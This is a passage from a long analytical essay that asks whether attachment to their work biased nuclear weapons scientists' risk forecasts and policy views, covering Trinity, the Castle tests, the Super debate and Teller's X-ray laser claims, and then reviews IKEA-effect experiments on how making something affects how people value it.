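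The cloud left detectable contamination over a strip about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide. Three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 20 R an hour in a canyon some 20 miles away. Joseph Hoffman, the only person with authority to order an evacuation, measured 15 R an hour at another spot. He did not order one because he believed the places with high readings were empty.

A couple named Ratliff and their young grandson lived about a mile from the canyon. The project had tried to map every household in the area but found this one only the day after the test. The doctors decided not to move them. Rain had probably washed fallout into the family's drinking water, and their dogs developed raw feet and skin sores. Hempelmann later estimated that the family received 49.4 R over six weeks, which was within the project's limit, and decades later he said, "We were just damn lucky."

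Oppenheimer's forecast was therefore wrong in the direction we would expect from attachment, but ignorance is enough to explain the error, since nobody had ever seen the fallout from a nuclear explosion. Haste and secrecy made the error more dangerous. General Groves insisted on 16 July so that President Truman would know the result during his talks with Stalin, and secrecy meant that nobody could warn the ranchers. Still, the team delayed the test from 4:00 to 5:30 that morning, mainly because rain would have brought the fallout down nearby, even though the delay made local people more likely to see the flash. It also kept an evacuation force on standby. The team would probably not have taken these precautions if attachment to the bomb had kept it from seeing the danger.

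The scientists' behavior after the war is more revealing because they were no longer in a hurry. In September 1945 parts of the Trinity crater still gave off 7 roentgens an hour, yet it became a tourist attraction. In October many scientists brought guests, including wives and a few children. Hempelmann wrote that nobody should enter the contaminated area except for scientific purposes, but the visits continued. Carr concludes that Hempelmann's Health Group had no real authority.

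These scientists must have thought the risk small, since people don't usually take their children somewhere they believe to be dangerous. This makes it less likely that they knew of a danger and kept quiet. Julian Mack, who had led a photography group at the test, posed at the site with his children, although he had called the explosion "terrible" because of its moral implications. Pride in the site may have affected the scientists' judgment. They were also used to working with radiation, and safety standards were looser then. Hempelmann worked on the same project but worried more, probably because his job was to deal with radiation injuries.

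Some of the laboratory's own staff soon suffered such injuries. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin had monitored the radiation while colleagues assembled the Trinity bomb. Daghlian died two months later, after an accidental chain reaction. Slotin died in the same way in May 1946, so the laboratory had not made its work safe enough after Daghlian's death.

### Predicted and actual yields in the Castle tests

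In the spring of 1954 the United States tested six hydrogen bomb designs in the Marshall Islands, in a series called Castle. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its scientists predicted that the first test, Bravo, would yield 6 to 7 megatons. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. Bravo yielded 15 megatons and remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

Most of the error came from the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When neutrons hit lithium, they can produce tritium, which is, like deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the two fuse readily. The designers counted on one form of lithium, lithium-6, to produce tritium. They expected the other form, lithium-7, which made up 60% of the lithium in Bravo, to do almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fed more fusion, and the extra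 neutrons split more uranium in the bomb.

The designers may not have simply forgotten lithium-7. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, argues in a reply to a reader that they were unsure how well it would burn and had already planned a test that depended on it. The reader had asked about a story they had found only in Lorna Arnold's history of the British hydrogen bomb, in which Los Alamos spotted the mistake but its warning reached the test site too late. J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical work, suspected that Bravo might exceed its prediction, but only by about 20%. The planners positioned aircraft for a much bigger explosion than they expected, and Bravo exceeded even that by about a quarter.

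The other five tests show whether the designers usually guessed low. The table combines the February 1954 predictions, the revised predictions made after Bravo, and the measured yields from *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland, 1982).

| Test, in firing order | Laboratory | First prediction (megatons) | Revised prediction | Measured yield | Measured yield ÷ first prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
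| Bravo | Los Alamos | 6 | none | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | Los Alamos | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Koon | Livermore | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Union | Los Alamos | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Yankee | Los Alamos | 8, for a different bomb | 9.5 | 13.5 | not comparable |
| Nectar | Los Alamos | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.69 | 0.94 |

Bravo, Romeo and Union exceeded the first predictions made for them, and Yankee exceeded its revised prediction. Nectar came close to its prediction, and Koon fell almost 90% short. Lithium-7 explains Bravo's extra yield, and probably Romeo's, since Romeo used natural lithium. It can't explain much of Union's, because Union's lithium was 95% lithium-6, so the designers must have got something else wrong too. After Bravo, they doubled their prediction for Romeo, but it was still too low.

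For a weapons designer, a big explosion is both a danger and a success. The low predictions therefore fit the idea that builders underestimate danger but contradict the idea that they overrate the power of what they make. Only Koon fits the second idea. Teller had worked on the device, which came from Livermore, the rival laboratory, and it failed because neutrons from its first stage heated the fuel too early. But Livermore had predicted a yield of 0.33 to 3.5 megatons, and such a wide range suggests that its designers were unsure of theYield.

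Fear of failure may also have kept predictions low. Carr writes that the physicist Norman Ramsey supposedly bet before Trinity that the yield would be zero, and that the first estimate of the actual yield was higher than many people had expected. Bethe told Horgan that his only worry at Trinity was that the bomb wouldn't explode, because he had helped design the part that started the chain reaction and thought it might not work.

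### Why Bravo's fallout reached the islands

Within five hours of the Bravo explosion, potentially lethal fallout was landing on the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away. Martin and Rowland estimated average exposures of 175 R for the 64 people on Rongelap, more than three times what the Ratliffs received, and 290 R for the 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat. One of the fishermen died that September.

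Martin and Rowland attribute the contamination to the unexpected yield and to winds that spread the debris further than planned. In the official history *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) find that the main mistake was about the cloud. The mistake originated with the Mike test of November 1952, the first test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb, which yielded 10.4 megatons.

Because nobody knew how much fallout a bomb like Mike would make, the planners removed all their staff from the test atoll and put the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, on a ship. Afterwards, monitors could account for only about 5% of the debris. Many planners concluded that the rest had risen into the stratosphere, where the air is calm, and would stay there until it was too dispersed and too weakly radioactive to hurt anyone nearby. (Debris that did stay up spread around the world, which became a separate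 dispute later in the 1950s.) Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that the fallout had blown out over the open sea, while the monitors seem to have been only on islands.

So the Mike test had given the planners very little information about fallout, and they took that as good news. Identification with their work could explain this, but they also had financial reasons to read it that way. Budgets for 1954 were smaller, and a 1953 policy document said that "every effort should be made" to avoid evacuating islanders. The work was also urgent, since in August 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen device that it could turn into an aircraft bomb.

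The planners added safety margins for the Bravo test. They assumed dangerous fallout would last 12 hours, although earlier tests had suggested 6. They included particles as small as 70 micrometres across, rather than 100, which doubled the predicted danger area. They also widened that area by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10.

These margins failed because they were all based on the same wrong assumptions about the cloud. The planners expected the dangerous debris to fall from a column 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere. The top of the cloud actually spread to about 100 miles across, and coarse grains of coral fell out of it within hours. To allow for this, Kunkle and Ristvet redrew the predicted danger area with roughly 40 to 50 extra miles on every side. The new area included Rongelap and Rongerik, another inhabited atoll.

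The wind forecast was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Nine hours after the explosion, a tracking aircraft found the heaviest contamination close to where the planners had expected it. A correct yield prediction might not have saved the islanders either. The planners expected the cloud to reach almost 100,000 feet even at the design yield, so its top would still have been in the stratosphere. They would have misjudged that part of the cloud in the same way, though it would have held less debris.

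Attachment to the bomb does not explain well who was complacent. Commander Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, had not designed anything, yet he was one of the strongest believers in the stratosphere theory. In March 1953 he proposed relaxing the rule that high-level winds must carry the cloud away from inhabited islands. The scientific leadership kept the rule because nobody had proved the theory. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported that debris might have fallen from the top of the cloud. But the planners calculated that such debris would take more than 12 hours to fall and would be harmless by then, so they treated his report as having no practical importance.

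Wellerstein calls the disaster "utterly avoidable" and blames hubris and incompetence. He is right that it was avoidable, since the planners had known just as little about fallout before the Mike test and had still moved the nearest islanders. Hubris is harder to establish, because the records give cost as a reason for not moving them again. The planners corrected themselves quickly once they had data. Within a week they had analyzed the cloud in detail, and before the Romeo test they changed their method to treat the source of the fallout as a wide area.

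### Predictions that few people remember

The same planners also made safety predictions that turned out well. In September 1952, before Mike, they met oceanographers and soil engineers to discuss whether the explosion could cause an underwater landslide and a tsunami. The oceanographers wrote that a destructive wave "can by no means be ruled out". The group judged the chance too small to justify changing the test much, but recommended precautions. Two other scientists studied whether dust from such bombs could cool the planet and found no appreciable chance of it. Mike caused neither a tsunami nor global cooling.

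Pate, who worried too little about fallout, argued in 1953 that large hydrogen bombs might start typhoons. Plank found errors in his theory, and time-lapse photographs of the 1952 tests showed no significant effect on the clouds. The task force withdrew Pate's report. Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, disagreed with Pate but thought withdrawing the report was too drastic, and he asked the US Weather Bureau to review it. A study of the Castle explosions later found no important change in the weather.

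These predictions are obscure because nothing went wrong. Atmospheric ignition is famous because it would have killed everyone, Trinity because it was the first test, and Bravo because its forecasts failed. Famous cases can show how an error happened, but not how often designers were wrong, because nobody has counted the times they were right. Castle comes closest to a fair sample because the table includes every test in the series. But five of the six bombs came from one laboratory and relied on much of the same physics, so a single mistake could make several predictions wrong.

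To calculate an error rate, historians would need every prediction the laboratories recorded before a test, including the unremarkable ones. Even then, they could not show that attachment caused the errors, because they would lack a control group of equally expert outsiders. Secrecy made such outsiders rare, since almost everyone allowed to see the design already worked for the weapons programme.

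## How weapons scientists argued over using, building and testing bombs

Between 1945 and 1988, American weapons scientists argued over whether to drop the atomic bomb on Japan, build the hydrogen bomb, keep testing in the atmosphere and develop a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Scientists who had built weapons took both sides in each argument. They mostly agreed that the weapons were terrible but disagreed about what Japan or the Soviet Union would do, so attachment explains few of their recommendations. It better explains why some of them, most clearly Edward Teller, expected a favourite design to work.

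### Chicago and Los Alamos in 1945

Byers explains in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002) that by early 1945 the Met Lab in Chicago had largely solved its main problems, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs. Doubts appeared first in Chicago, as we would expect if absorption in a task keeps people from thinking about its consequences. Younger scientists there organised seminars on the future of nuclear energy, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

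On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven Met Lab scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a reply now called the Franck Report. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) summarises their case. They expected other countries to have bombs within ten years, each able to destroy more than ten square miles of a city. The United States would be especially vulnerable because so many of its people and factories were in a few large cities. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder to agree on, so they wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first.

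Arthur Compton, the head of the Met Lab, forwarded the report with a note complaining that Franck's group had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also thought that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. Byers notes that the report did mention both points. On 16 June Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, advised the Interim Committee that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

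Neither side thought the bomb was safe. Franck's group wanted to prevent an arms race, while Compton wanted to end the war. Compton also trusted American power more than Franck's group did, and in 1946 he proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs.

The people who had authorised the work also had their reputations at stake, which is a conflict of interest rather than attachment. In March, General Groves had told the Under Secretary of War that flinching from using the bomb would make a "complete mess" of everything, including those reputations.

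In July, Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Met Lab's scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) records 150 votes.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most effective, militarily, for a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
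| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly, but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll result can be read in opposite ways because the second option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean an explosion over empty land or an attack on a naval base. If it meant an attack, 61% of the voters, those who chose options 1 and 2, wanted to bomb Japan straight away. If it meant a warning, 85%, everyone except those who chose option 1, wanted something less than immediate full use. But 87% chose one of the first three options, all of which allowed full use if Japan still refused to surrender. The poll therefore shows that most of these scientists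 wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender before full use, but not that they opposed using the bomb.

The poll's date is also doubtful. Daniels wrote that everyone voted on "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. A rare-book dealer quoted in Boing Boing's *The Manhattan Project Poll on the Use of Atomic Weapons, July 1945* (2008) places the poll before the Trinity test of 16 July, which would fit Thursday 12 July. If so, the voters did not yet know whether the bomb worked.

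Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, also wrote a petition to President Truman. In his cover letter to colleagues at other sites (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he said the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He argued that those who had worked on the bomb had a greater responsibility to speak because the public did not know about it. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was milder than he had first wanted. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Met Lab signed it, including Szilard and about a dozen people who worked in biology or health.

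Teller planned to collect signatures for Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics and knew too little about it. Teller said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had persuaded him. At Oak Ridge, many people signed before the military stopped the petition as a security risk. Groves did not pass it to Stimson's office until August, and it never reached Truman.

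We don't know how many scientists at Los Alamos had doubts, because nobody polled them and few had a chance to sign the petition. That makes it hard to treat Chicago and Los Alamos as a natural experiment, even though the Chicago group had finished its work while the Los Alamos group was still absorbed in it. The Los Alamos chemist Lilli Hornig heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but she believed the military had already decided.

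The two laboratories also differed in staff, information and leadership. The Met Lab's signers included biologists and health workers, who may have thought about the bomb differently from its designers. Compton had told the Met Lab's senior scientists about the Interim Committee, though accounts differ on whether he told them what it had recommended. He disagreed with his staff but forwarded their report and had them polled, while Oppenheimer discouraged the petition. That difference in leadership could explain most of the gap between the laboratories. Attachment to unfinished work can't explain Compton's view, because his laboratory's main work was done and he still wanted to use the bomb.

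### The dispute over the Super

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how most of the leading scientists who argued over the Super changed their minds, some of them several times.

| Scientist | Before Hiroshima | September 1945 | 1947–48 | Late 1949 | From 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Accepted the new design |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if the Soviets held back | Worked on it |
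| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For | Asked for a halt to tests in 1954 |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid it little attention | For | For |
| Bethe | No objection | No objection | No objection | Against | Worked on it |
| Teller | For | For | For | For | For |

Most of these changes followed events. After Hiroshima, four of the six turned against the Super. Support returned when talks on international control failed at the end of 1946. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, then split the group. The scientists' part in building the atomic bomb was the same throughout, so it can't explain why they kept changing sides.

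In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, advised the Atomic Energy Commission against developing the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Its members thought there was a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But nobody could test the design properly without exploding a whole bomb, and the weapon might destroy no more area per dollar than atomic bombs. Above all, they believed using it would mean slaughtering civilians.

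Six members wanted the United States to renounce the Super outright, to set an example and put some limit on war. They argued that atomic bombs would be enough to strike back if the Soviets attacked. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", but would have made renunciation depend on a Soviet pledge. They thought the United States could detect a Soviet test and so would not need inspectors to verify the pledge.

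Lee DuBridge, a member of the majority, worked out the military trade-off that December. The area a bomb destroys grows with its energy to the power of two-thirds:

area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3) = 1,000^(2/3) = 100

A bomb with a thousand times the energy would destroy only a hundred times the area. DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs could probably do as much damage to any realistic target as one Super, and that each Super would use up the material and reactor time needed for eight atomic bombs. Allowing for other costs, he concluded that the Super was only two or three times cheaper for the area it destroyed.

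Teller argued that the Soviets might already be ahead, and wrote that if they got the Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". He had argued since 1945 that the United States could delay the bomb but not prevent it, and that knowing its full danger would make international control more stable. Senator Brien McMahon saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage.

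Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez lobbied in Washington for the Super and for a reactor to make its tritium. Lawrence had paid little attention to the Super before that October, so the Soviet test, and perhaps his plans for the reactor, motivated him more than any long attachment to the weapon. Truman approved the programme in a seven-minute meeting in January 1950.

Attachment is easier to see in forecasts of whether the Super would work. Teller reported in October 1944 that it would probably become feasible soon after the first fission bomb. In April 1946 he helped write a Los Alamos conference report that concluded the bomb could probably be built and that "simple modifications" would fix any design faults. Philip Morrison called the work up to then "ingenious but uncritical". A year later Fermi told the advisory committee that the project needed a theorist of Teller's ability who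 was highly pessimistic about such bombs. Fermi seems to have worried that Teller was too committed to judge his own design.

In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe said that new calculations showed the basis for the technical optimism about the hydrogen bomb in autumn 1949 to be "very shaky, indeed". In 1950 Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that the reaction in deuterium would probably die out. When Teller defended the project that autumn, he was determined to continue but had no new design to offer.

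But Teller had not been alone in his optimism. In 1949 even the advisory committee, which opposed the bomb, gave it a better than even chance of success. Teller differed in staying confident after calculations counted against his design. In early 1951 he and Ulam found one that worked, using radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fuel instead of only heating it. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the earlier calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that the new design came only from Teller's "persistent belief". The same commitment seems to have led Teller to overrate the first design and then to have helped him find a better one.

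Opponents of the hydrogen bomb also had hopes that could distort their judgment. Bethe testified that his main motive for starting work on fusion in the summer of 1950 was to prove the bomb impossible. Ulam recalled that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad" to hear of difficulties with the existing design. That winter a panel under Oppenheimer judged that nobody was likely to develop the weapon within five years. Teller and Ulam reported their new idea in March 1951, and the first full-scale test followed in November 1952. The panel had been right about the old design but failed to foresee a new one, and its mistaken forecast was the one Oppenheimer would have wanted.

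The new design ended most of the opposition. Bethe said that once the bomb looked possible, he felt the United States should have it "first and as soon as possible". He had already agreed to consult on the project after the Korean War began in June 1950, so the design alone doesn't explain his involvement. Fermi and Rabi also worked on the bomb part-time. Oppenheimer found the design "technically sweet" but kept arguing for limits. In 1952 he sat on a State Department panel that tried to postpone the first test in the hope of a ban.

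Teller offered another explanation for Oppenheimer's opposition, telling the FBI in 1952 that Oppenheimer had achieved greatness with the atomic bomb and might resent anything that improved on it. Such resentment would be creator bias directed at a rival weapon, and it is possible. But it does not explain why Oppenheimer reluctantly supported the Super in 1947, when he already had credit for the atomic bomb, and then opposed it in 1949.

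### Fallout and "clean" bombs

After the Bravo test of 1954 spread fallout over inhabited islands, the argument moved to testing. Arthur Compton, who had supported the Super, asked the White House to stop the tests. The best-known opponent of testing was the chemist Linus Pauling, who had never worked on weapons. In January 1958 he and his wife took a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries to the United Nations. Teller and his colleague Albert Latter replied in *Life* magazine, and on 20 February Teller and Pauling debated on television.

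Pauling said that testing at the current rate would cause harmful mutations in 15,000 children a year, and that fallout also damaged the health of people already alive. Teller replied that nobody had proved any harm with decent statistics, and that very small doses might even be helpful, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Pauling-Teller Debate*. In print, he and Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being one ounce overweight. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, the chemist Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, went further and claimed that fallout could increase 15,000 times without hazard.

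The scientists disagreed partly about how to describe a small risk to a very large number of people. Roughly 100 million children were born worldwide each year in the late 1950s, so 15,000 of them would be about one in 7,000. A government might refuse to impose a risk of that size on everyone, even if a parent might ignore it. Teller's demand for clear statistics was also unfair. Such a small increase would be very hard to detect among ordinary cases of disease, so failing to detect it would not show that the tests were harmless.

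Later research supports Pauling better on cancer than on inherited disease. Radiation scientists now generally assume that even small doses slightly increase the risk of cancer. Some of the best evidence of harm comes from thyroid cancer in people who, as children, drank milk containing radioactive iodine from fallout. But studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no clear rise in inherited disease, so Pauling's figure of 15,000 was probably too high. Arms Control Wonk judges that he was right on the merits, which is fair if it refers to his main argument rather than that figure. Teller was right that most people received much less radiation from fallout than from natural sources, but wrong to take this as a reason to think fallout was harmless.

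Teller also promised that further tests would soon solve the problem by leading to "clean" explosives without radioactive debris, which could dig canals and crush rock for mining. No such explosive was ever built, because the fission explosion that sets off a hydrogen bomb leaves radioactive debris. Freeman Dyson had relied on the same hope when he judged Orion's fallout acceptable. Both men loved the technology and expected a future version to remove its danger. Teller also had a political reason to make the promise, since it let him use the harm from testing to argue for more tests.

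Most of Teller's case in the debate was political. He was born in Hungary and spoke of the people killed there and the freedom the country had lost. He said that the Soviets could not be trusted and that, for the time being, peace was possible only through force. Pauling replied that existing stockpiles deterred war and that more testing would help other countries get the bomb. The philosopher Sidney Hook agreed with Teller and called the effects of fallout part of "the tragic costs of freedom". Hook had built no bombs, so a person could reach that view without being attached to them. Pauling was not neutral either, because he was a pacifist and his work for disarmament was making him more famous.

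Some weapons builders agreed with Pauling that testing should stop. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to stop testing in 1958, Herbert York was one of the scientists who urged President Eisenhower to accept. York had been the first director of Livermore, the laboratory that Teller had campaigned to create. Eisenhower at first sided with the Pentagon against accepting, but both countries stopped testing that November. The pause lasted until September 1961, and the treaty banning atmospheric tests followed in August 1963.

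### Teller's letters on the X-ray laser

In the 1980s President Reagan wanted a defence against Soviet missiles, and Livermore was working on a laser that might provide one. A nuclear explosion in space would power beams of X-rays that could destroy missiles in flight. On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering.

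A year later, Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about Super-Excalibur, a much brighter version of the laser that existed mainly in theory. He said one laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile, if they were all in its field of view.

Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the laser, thought such claims "overly optimistic and technically incorrect". He drafted a letter telling Keyworth that the agreement was only qualitative and that many physics questions remained open. In another letter, to Nitze, he called a desk-sized weapon like Teller's "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he send neither letter. Woodruff complied, but he was able to give both men his views in person. He resigned as associate director in October 1985 and later filed a grievance.

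A member of Congress then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to investigate. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) found that Livermore's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. Three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff had reported that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". But he called the third agreement qualitative and said that judging the laser's potential as a weapon would require more experiments. Official plans also supported Teller's timetable for Excalibur, the less ambitious version of the laser, though they assumed funding that never came.

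This makes it hard to blame the optimism on one man's infatuation, but it does not clear Teller. The auditors used the official statements as their standard and did not determine which side was right. They found no official date for achieving Super-Excalibur's brightness, which Teller had suggested might take only a few years. They also did not check the records for anything like his claim about the desk-sized laser. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported that claim, though he later said that none refuted it either. The Livermore scientists the auditors interviewed disagreed with one another.

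Money could have influenced everyone involved. In his unsent letter to Nitze, Woodruff wrote that Excalibur would need about $150 million a year for several years, and Batzel said he objected because of that request for funds. Woodruff's laboratory would have gained from more optimism, yet he was more cautious than Teller. That fits MacKenzie's certainty trough if Woodruff counts as the maker and Teller as a committed supporter.

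Keyworth was also sceptical of the laser, which never became a weapon. In June 1985 he warned the White House chief of staff that Teller would probably promote it to Reagan and ask for $50–80 million. Keyworth (1985), in *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President*, called its feasibility "uncertain". He also said that a working laser would be a powerful first-strike weapon and so could make war more likely, a danger that doesn't appear in the passages GAO quotes from Teller's letters.

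### What attachment explains about Teller

Anticommunism explains most of what Teller recommended after the war, and why McMahon, who had built no weapons, agreed with him about the Super. Rivalry may explain some of Teller's hostility to Oppenheimer and his campaign for a second laboratory. Funding explains the first push for the Super less well, because Galison and Bernstein found that industry had little part in that debate. Funding mattered more in the 1980s, when Livermore needed money for nuclear tests.

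These explanations fit Teller's war years less well. He spent nearly all of the last year of the war on the Super, while most of his colleagues at Los Alamos were trying to finish the fission bomb. Oppenheimer had given the Super a low priority, and nobody expected it to be ready in time for the war. Teller seems to have been deeply attached to the problem before the Cold War gave him a strategic reason to solve it.

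Teller's reaction to failure is even more revealing. Ulam heard that the bad results of 1950 had once driven him to tears of frustration. Someone who worried only about the Soviet Union had reason to welcome those results, because if a hydrogen bomb was impossible, Stalin could not have one either. Bethe reasoned this way, saying that conclusive proof that the bomb was impossible would have been the greatest security for the United States. Teller could reply that one failed design did not prove this and that the Soviets might find a better one, but he plainly wanted the bomb to work.

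Teller was less possessive about credit. After 1951 Bethe called the new design a stroke of genius, while Teller presented it as a natural outgrowth of earlier work. Bethe's account supported his view that Oppenheimer had not delayed the bomb, because nobody could have predicted such an idea. Teller was willing to make his own achievement look smaller to support his claim that more effort would have produced the bomb sooner.

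Other scientists who could claim as much credit for their weapons argued for limits. Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped start the American bomb project, but he tried to restrain the bomb's use and later opposed the Super. Bethe took out a patent on a hydrogen bomb in 1949 and was campaigning against it within months.

In the late 1950s, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov calculated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm about 10,000 people. In 1961 he urged Khrushchev not to resume testing. Khrushchev rejected the advice, and Sakharov went back to work on the bombs for the new tests because he still believed his country needed them.

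## Experiments on how people judge what they have made

Edward Teller overrated his first design for the hydrogen bomb, but the archives can't show whether he did so because it was his. Enrico Fermi was less enthusiastic about the design, but he and Teller may have judged ideas differently even before Teller came up with it. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who makes the thing being judged.

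These experiments show fairly well that making something increases people's attachment to it and often the price they put on it. The evidence that making something changes people's estimate of its risk is much weaker. In the most direct test, which concerned financial risk, making something had no effect.

### Boxes, origami and Lego

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named the effect after the Swedish company that sells furniture in pieces. In their first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. Each student then bid the most they would pay for the box, and the experimenters drew a price at random. Students who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price. The bid decided whether they bought the box but not what they paid, so they had no reason to bid more or less than it was worth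 to them.

Builders bid 78 cents for the box on average, and non-builders bid 48 cents. Builders also liked it more, rating it 3.8 on a seven-point scale against 2.5. Nobody could customise the box, so the difference can't be explained by builders having made it suit them better.

The next experiment used origami frogs and cranes. Beginners bid about 23 cents for the one they had folded, but other people bid only 5 cents for the same origami. People bid 27 cents for origami that experienced folders had made, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued an expert's.

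People who would pay 23 cents for a crumpled frog they folded may be fond of it rather than mistaken about what it is worth to others. To check, Norton and colleagues had 14 more students fold cranes and guess what the average student would bid for them. The students guessed 21 cents, about the same as their own bids of 19 cents. They seem to have believed that others would value their cranes as much as they did, and the earlier bids suggest they were wrong. This is the result closest to creator bias, because it concerns a belief about the world rather than a private fondness, but it comes from a very small sample.

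In the third experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with small Lego sets and bid on both their own set and their partner's.

| What the student did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it, then took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it assembled bid reliably more for their own. In the last experiment, 39 students assembled storage boxes, and the experimenters stopped some of them before the final two steps. Those who finished bid $1.46, while those who were stopped bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues concluded that labour leads people to place a higher value on what they make only when they complete the task.

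The effect seems to shrink when people leave the work unfinished or take it apart, but these experiments don't show that it disappears. Students who dismantled their Lego still bid 14 cents more for their own set, and with 40 people in that group, a small real effect could easily look like chance. The unfinished-box experiment had no group that built nothing, so it can't show whether partial work added any value.

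The role of completion in these experiments also doesn't fit well with what the bomb scientists described. Many of them were most drawn to the work while the bomb was unfinished, and Robert Wilson considered the project over once the test had worked. Wanting to finish something may be a different kind of attachment from fondness for the finished thing, and these experiments measured only fondness.

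### Effort, competence and ownership

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the IKEA effect, and *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) points out that all three could be true at once.

The Lego experiment counts against one possible explanation, effort justification, which holds that people who have worked hard for something persuade themselves that it was worth the trouble. If that were the cause, people would overvalue what they made more the harder they had worked on it, and someone who spent ten years on a weapon should overvalue it a great deal. But the students who built and then dismantled their Lego bid less than those who only built it, even though they had done more work.

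Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, tested effort more directly by asking 128 children aged five and six to stick either ten pieces or five onto a foam toy monster. The children then shared out coins to show how much different toys were worth. Those who had attached ten pieces did not increase their valuation of their monster any more than those who had attached five. This is only weak evidence against effort justification, because sticking eyes on a monster is fun and the children may not have thought of it as effort.

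Another explanation is that a finished object makes people feel competent. Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012), in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, had some people build a Lego car and gave others the same car ready-made. Builders bid $1.20 for the car and non-builders bid $0.57. Builders were also prouder of the car and more eager to show it off, and these feelings statistically accounted for much of the gap in bids. Builders were in a better mood as well, but that did not explain their higher bids.

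Mochon and colleagues then tried to remove the need to feel competent. Before the building task, some students wrote about the value that mattered most to them, which usually makes people feel more secure about themselves. Others wrote about a value they had ranked ninth. Only the second group showed the IKEA effect, although the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. In a separate experiment, people who had just struggled with very hard maths problems were more likely to want to assemble a bookcase themselves than people who had solved easy ones (58% against 33%). If the need to feel competent is the main cause, a scientist with many other achievements should overvalue any one design less than someone whose reputation depends on it, although nobody in these experiments had that much at stake.

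The last explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), this feeling can grow from controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. Weapons designers and AI developers often do all three with what they build.

Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, reproduced the original effect and found that psychological ownership helped to explain it. However, their evidence for this explanation was a correlation between how much ownership people felt and how highly they valued what they had made. Something else, such as being pleased with the result, could have caused both.

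### Feelings change more easily than prices

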